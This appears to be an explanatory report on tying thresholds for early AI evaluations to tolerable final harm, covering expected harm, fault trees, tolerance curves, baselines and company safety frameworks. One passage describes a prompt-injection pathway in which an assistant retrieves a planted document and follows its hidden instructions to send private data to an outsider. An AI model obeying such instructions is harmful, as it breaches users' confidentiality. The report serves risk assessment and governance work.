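# Setting thresholds for early AI evaluations from the final harm they are meant to prevent

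## Why early tests need thresholds, and how a threshold can be tied to harm

A threshold, in the evaluation of AI systems, is a test result at which somebody has to stop the project, test further or add safeguards. Developers of the largest systems already set thresholds for finished models. They can also set them earlier, while the system is only a plan, a small prototype or a half-trained network, and decisions are easiest to change. But an early threshold is much harder to justify because the harm it should prevent is so far away. For example, a company may commit money to a training run months before the model comes out. Another firm might then connect the model to software tools, and a stranger might use it to break into a hospital's computers, harming patients.

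Evidence from the harm itself would come too late to prevent it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same problem in cybersecurity, where the difficulty is how to identify thresholds before harms appear at scale.

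Few specialists dispute that assessment should start early. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% that they should also do so before training one. It is less clear which findings should halt the work. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate.

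### Early evaluation units

An early evaluation unit is a part or stage of an AI system that someone can test before the system is finished. Below, "model" means the trained neural network, and "system" means the model with its tools, memory, filters and user interface. The table lists the units in roughly chronological order and ends with the whole system for comparison.

| Unit | What testers can measure | What they still cannot see |
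|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Planned computing power, amount and kind of data, trends from earlier models | Any ability of the actual model |
| Small trial model | Prediction error, scores on easier tasks, the change in both as size grows | Abilities that appear only in larger models |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) | Scores on the tests that the finished model will face | Effects of the remaining training |
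| Component, such as a search tool or a content filter | Its error rate, its behaviour under attack | Its behaviour once joined to the rest |
| Finished model without tools | Knowledge, reasoning, short tasks | Performance over many steps with software and memory |
| Whole system | Long tasks from start to end, help to people in trials | Conduct of users, attackers and defenders after release |

Here, a component is a separate piece of software, not a region of the neural network. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an engineer can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and breakers and then combining their failure rates. A modern neural network does not divide into parts this way. Testers therefore cannot add up the safety of the parts, and each component tested early gives them only partial information about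 a system that has not been built yet.

Early tests also tend to understate what a model will be able to do, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Scores depend on capability elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open research problems, warns that results may depend heavily on the tools and set-up around the model. It adds that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so a checkpoint from the initial run misses a growing share of what the finished model will be able to do.

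### Risk, expected harm and added harm

Final harm is damage in the world, such as deaths, injuries or money lost, at the end of a chain of events involving the AI system. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. To get a single number, analysts calculate expected harm. They list the possible outcomes over a stated period, multiply each outcome's probability by its severity, and add the products.

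expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

In an invented example, network intrusions in a region have a 9% chance of causing $10 million of damage in a given year, a 1% chance of causing $1 billion, and otherwise cause none. Expected harm is 0.09 × $10 million plus 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10.9 million. A new AI system then raises the two chances to 14% and 2%, which raises expected harm to $21.4 million. The difference, $10.5 million, is the harm added by the system. Of that, $10 million comes from the increased chance of the billion-dollar outcome, which will probably not happen in any given year and which no laboratory test can reproduce.

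The baseline is the situation without the system, and the choice of baseline matters. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companies state the risk they accept as "marginal risk", the increase over what existing models and other technologies already pose. Measured this way, each new release can add little risk while the total keeps rising. Researchers can measure part of the difference the system makes through uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without access to it. These studies measure a change in what people can do, which is still several steps away from a change in harm.

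Those steps make up a risk pathway, a chain that leads from a property of the AI system to final harm. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an AI assistant that takes in outside documents and answers questions from them. The source is its ability to take in documents. The hazard closest to that source in the chain is a malicious document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, later retrieves it during a routine query, and follows the instructions by sending private data to an outsider. The final harm is a breach of someone's confidentiality.

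### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, so it suits the forecast stage. But compute is a poor guide to harm, because two models trained with the same amount can differ in their data, their later training and the tools around them. Regulators can best use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

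A capability threshold is a level of measured or described ability that triggers a set action, such as adding safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm at a given level of ability. Most company policies use capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber attacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

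A risk threshold, also called a risk tolerance, is the highest probability of final harm, the largest amount of it, or both, that the deciding body accepts. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a strict example from aviation, where the probability of a catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight hour. Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits of this kind.

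Company policies sometimes mix ability and harm in their wording. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare OpenAI's threshold with Google DeepMind's, which applies when a model gives enough help with cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's if attackers had little use for its abilities or defenders coped well.

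Risk thresholds are defined by the harm people care about, but risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. Testers can check whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold, but they also need a reason to set that threshold at one level of ability rather than another. Anterola and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal that uses both. Analysts set the capability threshold using a risk threshold and a model of the pathways to harm, and developers then rely mainly on the capability threshold when they decide whether to release.

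### Forward and backward reasoning

Safety engineers connect causes with damage from both ends. Forward analysis starts from the system's properties and follows the pathways to an estimate of harm. Its simplest tool is the event tree, a diagram that begins with one event and follows the possible sequels in time order, with a yes or a no at each step. Suppose an attacker asks an AI model for help in breaking into a hospital network. With invented probabilities, the tree has four ends:

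| Does the model give usable help? | Does the attacker get in? | Do the defenders fail to stop the attack? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | No AI-assisted attack | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | – | Failed attack | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Contained intrusion | 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hospital systems shut down | 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01 |

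If attackers make a hundred such requests a year, the tree predicts an average of one shutdown a year. That estimate counts only attacks that the model helps with. An attacker may go ahead even if the model refuses to help, and the damage from that attack belongs in the baseline.

Backward analysis starts from the damage. A fault tree puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through the conditions that could produce it, which it joins by "gates". At an AND gate every condition must hold; at an OR gate one is enough. The same shutdown looks like this:

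```
Hospital systems shut down (0.01)
└─ AND
   ├─ Model gives usable help (0.50)
   ├─ Attacker gets in, given that help (about 0.20)
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ by deceiving an employee (0.12)
   │     └─ through a flaw in the software (0.09)
   └─ Defenders fail to stop it, given entry (0.10)
```

For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. For an OR gate with independent routes, the analyst subtracts the probability that every route fails from one, so routes with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.09 give 1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − 0.09), or about 0.20. Anterola and colleagues use both rules in their model of cyber attacks, multiplying the probabilities of an attack's phases and treating deception and software flaws as alternative ways in. Unlike the event tree, the backward view shows which conditions to target to reduce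 shutdowns, and which of them a limit on the AI model would affect.

Looser versions of both directions exist for cases where nobody has probabilities. In scenario analysis, planners pick a few driving forces, such as the number of competing companies or the approach of regulators, combine them into several possible futures, and examine each future for risks. That is forward reasoning, and Koessler and Schuett caution that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true. The fishbone method reasons backward. Its users write the unwanted event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and keep asking why it might occur. For a burst aircraft tyre, one answer is that the tyres do not match, and behind that lies a mechanic who replaced an old tyre with a newer type. (Wisakanto and colleagues list fishbone diagrams among the forward tools, which fits the way people read them better than the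 way people build them.)

Koessler and Schuett doubt that event trees and fault trees are enough for catastrophic risks from AI, because the diagrams reduce causes to linear sequences of yes-or-no events. This leaves out feedback, such as rival companies cutting corners because the others do. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find routes to failure that nobody included in the diagram. Both objections hold, and the second means that the risk estimate will be too low when a route is missing from the tree.

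### Where the AI version comes from

Probabilistic risk assessment is the full numerical form of this reasoning. It gained prominence in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of event sequences that would damage a reactor core. Koessler and Schuett credit Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum with one early application to AI, a 2017 proposal to use fault trees and event trees for a scenario in which a single superintelligent system escapes control.

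Wisakanto and colleagues extended the approach to general-purpose AI as a whole. Assessors can use their framework to reason forward from an ability to a harm, or backward from a harm to the abilities it requires. Going forward, an assessor might start with advanced reasoning ability and trace a path through an exploited software flaw to the disruption of a power grid. Going backward, the assessor might start with mass manipulation of the public and find that it requires a system that combines sophisticated reasoning with knowledge of human behaviour. Because AI has no long record of failures to count, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate probabilities in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact figures. Working backward identifies which abilities matter, but a further calculation is needed to determine how much of an ability is too much.

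*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed identifying unacceptable levels of risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, using methods from probabilistic risk assessment to make the estimates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) suggested classifying AI systems by expected harm and setting required precautions for each class. Anterola and colleagues went furthest, with a model that links test scores to expected harm.

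No single text standardises the whole procedure for getting from a tolerable level of harm to a threshold for a test on an unfinished system, and the procedure has no agreed name. Its parts come from separate work on risk thresholds, quantitative risk modelling, probabilistic risk assessment and early-warning tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field and finds that developers' safety practices often do not match established risk management. Structured methods for assessing harms that have not yet happened are common in nuclear safety and flight control, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that they are not yet widely used for AI.

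### From tolerable harm to an early test

In the hospital example, a deciding body first states its risk tolerance, say 2 shutdowns in every 1,000 requests for help, compared with the 10 that the trees give. The pathway model, here three probabilities multiplied together, connects that figure with the steps before it. The analyst then inverts the model, solving for one step while holding the others fixed, and finds that the chance of usable help must fall from 0.50 to 0.10. A weaker AI model could lower that chance, as could a safeguard such as a filter on requests, which leaves the AI model's ability unchanged. Better defence at the hospital would also meet the tolerance, with the chance of usable help still at 0.50, if it cut the defenders' failure rate from 0.10 to 0.02. The limit on the AI model therefore always depends on assumptions about other people.

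Analysts obtain many of these probabilities by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists, because no test measures them directly. To estimate the AI model's own contribution, they need a risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for a quantity in the risk model. Suppose they judge that a finished model without safeguards stays within the limit as long as it solves no more than 40% of a set of intrusion tasks. The developer then has to predict what score at a checkpoint a third of the way through training would lead to 40% at the end. If the best estimate is 15%, the threshold should be lower, because the prediction may be wrong and training continues while people decide what to do. The developer might set it at 10%, which leaves a safety margin of five percentage points.

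## How much final harm is tolerable

The hospital example began with a tolerance of 2 shutdowns in every 1,000 requests for help. If attackers make 100 requests a year, that allows one shutdown every five years. If the model becomes popular with attackers and they make 100,000 requests a year, it allows 200 shutdowns a year. Whoever sets the tolerance and wants to limit total damage has to decide how much damage to accept, over what period and from which systems, before anyone can work backward to a limit on a test result.

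### Forms of tolerance

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer to state a tolerance as expected harm per unit of time, such as an average of ten deaths a year. When nobody can quantify severity, they suggest describing a scenario in words and limiting its probability, such as a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

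A limit on the probability of a scenario is easier to write, but it can allow more harm than it seems to. A 10% chance each year comes to about 65% over ten years, if the years are independent. The limit could also be read as applying to each model or to all models together, and five models that each carried an independent 10% chance would together carry a 41% chance each year. If the scenario is damage to infrastructure, the same limit applies to an hour's blackout and a burst dam.

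A different weakness of expected harm is that it can hide the difference between frequent small harms and a rare catastrophe. In an invented case, misuse of one AI model causes ten hospital outages a year, each of which kills one patient. Misuse of another model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. Both average ten deaths a year, so a tolerance stated as expected harm treats them as equal. After ten years the outages will have killed about a hundred people, and investigators will have had a hundred cases to learn from. The epidemic will almost certainly not have happened, so the second model's record will look perfect. The first estimate is also easier to check. If there are really twenty outages a year, hospital records will reveal the mistake within months, but a decade without an epidemic could not show whether its annual chance was 1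 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000.

One remedy is a curve that allows less probability as severity rises. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators who limit deaths seem to use several pairs of probability and severity much more often than a single pair. An F/N diagram shows such limits as a line. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many. A simple version of the line is

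F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

where C sets the general level of strictness and a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls. With C at an invented value of 20, the limits are:

| Deaths in one event | Permitted frequency with a = 1 | Permitted frequency with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 20 a year | 20 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 50,000 years |
| 1,000,000 or more | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 50 billion years |

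The outages pass under either rule. The epidemic, at 1 in 100,000 years, passes when a is 1 and fails by a factor of 500,000 when a is 2. Choosing the exponent therefore involves a moral judgement about how much worse it is to lose a million people at once than one at a time. Someone who counts every death equally would keep a at 1, and could object that a steeper line makes society spend more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than a death in an ordinary accident. A defender of the steeper line can reply that a disaster on that scale also destroys the hospitals and governments that survivors need, so the death toll understates the harm.

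Risk tiers are a coarser version of the same idea. *Risk Tiers* (2025), by Caputo, Campos and colleagues, reports on the Oxford Martin convening on classifying AI systems by expected harm. It illustrates the tiers with a grid of likelihood and severity. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable. For harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to fundamental rights, it proposes describing a scenario and assigning the top tier if all of it occurs and a lower tier if only part does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use it to compare unlike risks.

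### What the number covers

A tolerance that covers fewer kinds of harm should be stricter. US regulators of rocket launches once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is roughly the sum of the earlier limits.

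The same arithmetic applies to models and companies. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a catastrophe from the whole AI industry, which consists of ten companies with two models each. Equal shares would leave each model with 1 in 20,000. If officials instead applied the 1 in 1,000 limit to every model separately, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year, twenty times what the government meant to accept. Caputo and colleagues observe that discussion often concentrates on the procedures of individual companies, although society takes on the risk from all of them together. An industry-wide limit is harder to enforce, though. Officials would have to decide how much of the allowance each company gets, and every new company would shrink the others' shares. (Analysts face a similar problem when they divide a tolerance among the pathways to harm.)

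The period over which a limit applies also matters. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside that period. A limit over the system's lifetime would include it. Over five years of use, an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 200. A lifetime is hard to define when a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because others can keep using their copies after the company withdraws its own.

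The deciding body also needs a rule for which effects of AI to count. Koessler and colleagues describe one option, counting only direct effects, which would include harm to users and attacks by criminals but leave out jobs lost to AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* takes a much wider view and includes inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms among the harms that could become intolerable. The wider definition leaves out less, but the harms it covers have no common unit in which to add them together.

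### Added harm and the rising baseline

A tolerance can limit the total level of a risk or only the harm that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit added harm for existing dangers, such as cyber attacks. They would state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a danger that only AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero, so the total and the increase are the same.

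The right baseline for a new model is less clear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, small increases add up. Suppose cyber attacks cost a country $100 million a year before AI, and a regulator lets each new model raise that cost by at most $5 million compared with the models already available. After 20 releases that each add the full $5 million, the yearly cost is $200 million. If the regulator had kept the same limit but measured the increase from the pre-AI cost, the second release would have failed.

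European transport regulators require new systems to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This rule can keep total risk from rising when a new train replaces an old one. It protects people less when applied to AI, because a new model is often used alongside existing models and adds to their risk.

Comparison with competitors creates a further problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause from the May 2025 policy of the AI developer Anthropic. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer has dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". (Anthropic released a new version of the policy in February 2026.) This reasoning is sound for each company separately but can miss the harm they cause together.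 If two companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing either one leaves attackers with the other, so each company can truthfully claim to add almost nothing even if the pair has doubled the damage. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version in which companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A fixed baseline avoids this, but it becomes more hypothetical every year, because nobody can observe what attackers would now be doing in a world without AI.

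### Choosing the level

Some regulators in other industries based their limits on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. A few weighed costs against benefits, and most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. This may be why many of them use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

Regulators agree far less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under Britain's rule for transporting dangerous substances, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under Switzerland's rule for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion is acceptable. The acceptable risk in the British rule is a thousand times higher than the unacceptable risk in the Swiss one, so an AI regulator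 who wanted to copy an existing limit would have to decide which one.

Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary to weigh AI's costs and benefits systematically, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. They identify three trade-offs.

Larger benefits can justify a looser limit, but regulators need a way to measure them. Maritime regulators used company revenue as the measure. From aviation data, they estimated how much benefit society should receive in return for the risk of one death, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance may never add to the revenue of the company whose model contributed to it. Caputo and colleagues add that it is hard to predict how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer, and would keep risk tiers focused on harm until measurement improves. The people who benefit may also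 differ from those who are harmed. Regulators can allow for this by protecting some groups more strictly, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Safety measures also take money, time and effort. Many industries account for this by using two limits, rather than loosening a single limit when safety measures are expensive. An activity cannot go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, however expensive it would be to make it safer. If the risk is below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce it further. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable". The British nuclear regulator sets the upper limit on the risk of death for a member of the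 public at 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and the lower limit at 1 in a million. This standard would oblige an AI company to install a cheap and effective filter even if its model's risk was already below the upper limit. Critics say the standard is vague and discourages innovation.

Under uncertainty, officials may hold back a safe model or let through a dangerous one. Those who worry more about letting through a dangerous model will set a stricter tolerance, and they should record that they made it stricter for this reason. Analysts may also choose pessimistic probabilities, and testers may add a safety margin to the test score. If they all allow for the same uncertainty without telling each other, nobody will know how cautious the final threshold is.

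### What laws and companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Since then, lawmakers and companies have published several definitions of severe harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, defines catastrophic risk partly by the number of casualties or the amount of property damage from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" in a similar way. Stelling and colleagues quote figures from the policies of OpenAI and xAI. The table lists them alongside the aviation limit.

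| Where the definition appears | Severity | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No figure |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | No figure |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No figure |
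| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |

Only the aviation rule sets a tolerable rate of failure. Campos and colleagues calculate that it allows one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, and an engineer can work backward from that to the reliability a part needs. SB 53's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't quantify either word. It helps determine which dangers a large developer's published safety framework must address, but a company could comply whether it accepted a 1% or a 0.001% chance of catastrophe. OpenAI's financial threshold is also at least a hundred times California's, so an attack that caused $20 billion in damage would count as catastrophic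 under the law but fall short of severe harm by OpenAI's financial measure.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The highest score for defining a risk tolerance was Meta's 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%.

The companies did better at describing what they want to prevent. Eight of them scored at least 25% on that criterion, and Meta scored 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area it covers, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Their totals were lower because no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had set its tolerance. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for risks from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that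 its developers did not intend.

These scores depend on judgement, although anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability. They cover only published frameworks, so a company with a strict internal limit would get no credit for it. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, most of whom also worked at SaferAI. A company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle is bound to score badly.

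### Who should decide

Schuett and colleagues put the question of who should set thresholds to specialists in the autumn of 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part could rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds, with these average scores:

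| Who should set thresholds | Average |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They favoured separate risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). They were willing to hear from more groups than they would put in charge, and rated input from academic institutions at 1.43, AI companies at 1.12 and the public at 0.66.

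Participants disagreed on a question directly relevant to backward analysis, which is whether developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Those from outside the private sector tended to agree that they should (0.70), while those from the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08). The survey is limited as evidence because its questions about who should decide covered every kind of threshold, including those for computing power, and it did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool in the first place. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds seem desirable. Some of the 45 people who took part in their open online consultation warned against leaving the decision to a narrow group that companies could influence.

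The main argument for having regulators decide is legitimacy. People who never chose to use an AI system may die if it fails, and Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much of that risk a society accepts. They also expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, especially on the leading systems, which carry the most risk. Governments also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about the number and skill of likely attackers.

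Companies know more about what their models can do and how customers use them. They also employ many of the technical experts, and they can act before a legislature does. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance eventually, through a democratic process. Until then, they want companies to publish their own tolerances after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They argue that a company already accepts some level of risk whenever it decides which safeguards are enough, and that outsiders currently cannot see that level.

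The two roles can be combined. A regulator could set the tolerance and let companies choose the capability thresholds and safeguards that meet it, which Koessler and colleagues think would encourage cheaper and better safeguards. Officials would then have to check risk estimates that companies have an incentive to keep low, and might need to produce their own. Survey participants were neutral on a similar arrangement, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies set the individual thresholds.

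Whoever sets the tolerance should do so before seeing the risk estimate, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. With early evaluations, this means setting it before the company tests its first checkpoint. Once the company has those results, it knows which tolerance would let the training continue.

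## Forward analysis: from a system's abilities to expected harm

Once a deciding body has set its tolerance for harm, analysts use forward analysis to estimate how much harm the system would cause. They list the hazards, write down the pathways from each hazard to harm, and divide each pathway into steps. They then estimate how often those steps succeed today, how AI would change them, and how much harm the changes would add. This work can start before the system exists, because analysts can estimate how a hypothetical system with certain abilities would change the figures.

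### Finding the hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the system, so that the assessment doesn't depend on which hazards are well known. Their assessors go through the system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do, such as send email). For each item, they ask what harm it could enable or trigger, and how that harm could spread through society.

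Suppose a developer plans an AI assistant for office work that will write persuasive messages, speak in a natural voice, know how businesses pay their bills, and be able to make phone calls. None of these is alarming alone, but a criminal with access to all of them could pose as a supplier and persuade a company to pay into the wrong account. Before training, the developer knows the planned tools much better than the eventual abilities, so it can list most of the affordances at the forecast stage and add abilities as test results come in.

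Such lists grow quickly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call the resulting set of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. For cyber attacks, they describe each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. They remove the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour attacks that have been common in the past and that AI seems likely to make more effective or more frequent. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This argument is weaker for an early evaluation, because a system that is still being planned may not reach users for a year.

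### From a pathway to a formula

Analysts turn the fraud hazard into a pathway by writing down what the criminal has to do. He must reach an employee who can order payments, persuade that employee to order one, and get the payment past the company's checks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises AI companies to set out attacks this way, using established cybersecurity frameworks. It also advises them to update the pathways regularly, because attackers change their methods and AI may shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

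For one pathway, the calculation is:

expected harm = attempts a year × probability of success × harm per success

If every step has to succeed, analysts multiply the steps' probabilities, as in the hospital example. In an invented example, criminals make 2,000 attempts a year. They reach the right employee half the time, persuade one in five of those employees and get one in ten of the resulting payments past the checks. The probability of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 20 attempts succeed each year. At $2 million per success, the expected harm is $40 million a year.

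If either of two independent routes is enough to complete a step, the OR-gate rule gives the step's probability of success as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the probabilities that each route succeeds. Suppose that a criminal with an AI system can get past the checks by imitating a manager's voice on the phone (0.2) or by forging paperwork (0.125). Both fail with a probability of 0.8 × 0.875, or 0.7, so the step succeeds with a probability of 0.3. This assumes that he can try both. If a failed phone call would alert the company, he has to choose one route, and his best chance is 0.2. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule for such choices, and analysts who apply the OR-gate rule to them will overestimate the harm.

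Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the pathway. Narrow steps are easier to match with a test, and they show where attackers usually fail. But when Murray and colleagues ask an expert for the overall chance that a government's hackers get into a network, the expert can allow for routes that nobody has written down. Once they divide that step into named routes, the estimate leaves out any other routes. Experts may also picture different methods for the same narrow step, so that their combined figures don't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert could estimate each step, and stop earlier if records show how often the larger step succeeds.

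Other hazards are better divided differently. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, splits the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage. It finds that the main bottleneck is developing a rare and very powerful kind of software exploit, so evaluators know to test for that ability. The fraud formula accounts for willingness only through the number of attempts.

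Wisakanto and colleagues use a coarser formula that multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. The first is useful early on. Before training, a developer may think there is only a 30% chance that the model will be able to imitate a voice convincingly, and the fraud formula does not account for that uncertainty.

### The baseline

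Murray and colleagues estimate the harm without AI from historical rates, case studies and reports by police, government agencies and security companies. An expert then reviews each model. Attackers publish very little about their work, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Failed attacks are especially hard to count. For instance, if the fraud statistics left out every attempt that never reached the right employee, an analyst would count 1,000 attempts instead of 2,000. Multiplying that count by the first step's success rate of 0.5 would halve it again and give a baseline of $20 million.

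AI may also have already affected the figures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack. Their baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI that can solve even the easiest task in the chosen tests. Most of their statistics come from the two or three years before the study, and they note that in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of those tests. Even so, if some criminals were already getting useful help from AI, the estimate of baseline harm is too high and the estimate of added harm is too low.

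To test whether expert review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a reviewer. He objected to all three. For example, they had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. However, they had warned him that some values might be false. The experiment shows that a specialist who has been warned notices large errors, but it is little evidence of whether the original 50% was right.

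### How AI changes the figures

Suppose the planned assistant would raise the chance of getting past the company's checks from 0.1 to 0.3 and change nothing else.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reach an employee who can order payments | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persuade the employee | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Get the payment past the checks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Successful frauds a year | 20 | 60 |
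| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm a year | $40 million | $120 million |

The added harm is $80 million a year.

AI could also change the number of attempts, by letting existing criminals work faster or by attracting new ones, so Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. If attempts rose to 3,000 and nothing else changed, the added harm would be $20 million. If the chance of passing the checks also rose to 0.3, the added harm would be $140 million. A company that assessed each ability separately and added the results would miss $40 million of this, because the extra attempts would also be more likely to succeed.

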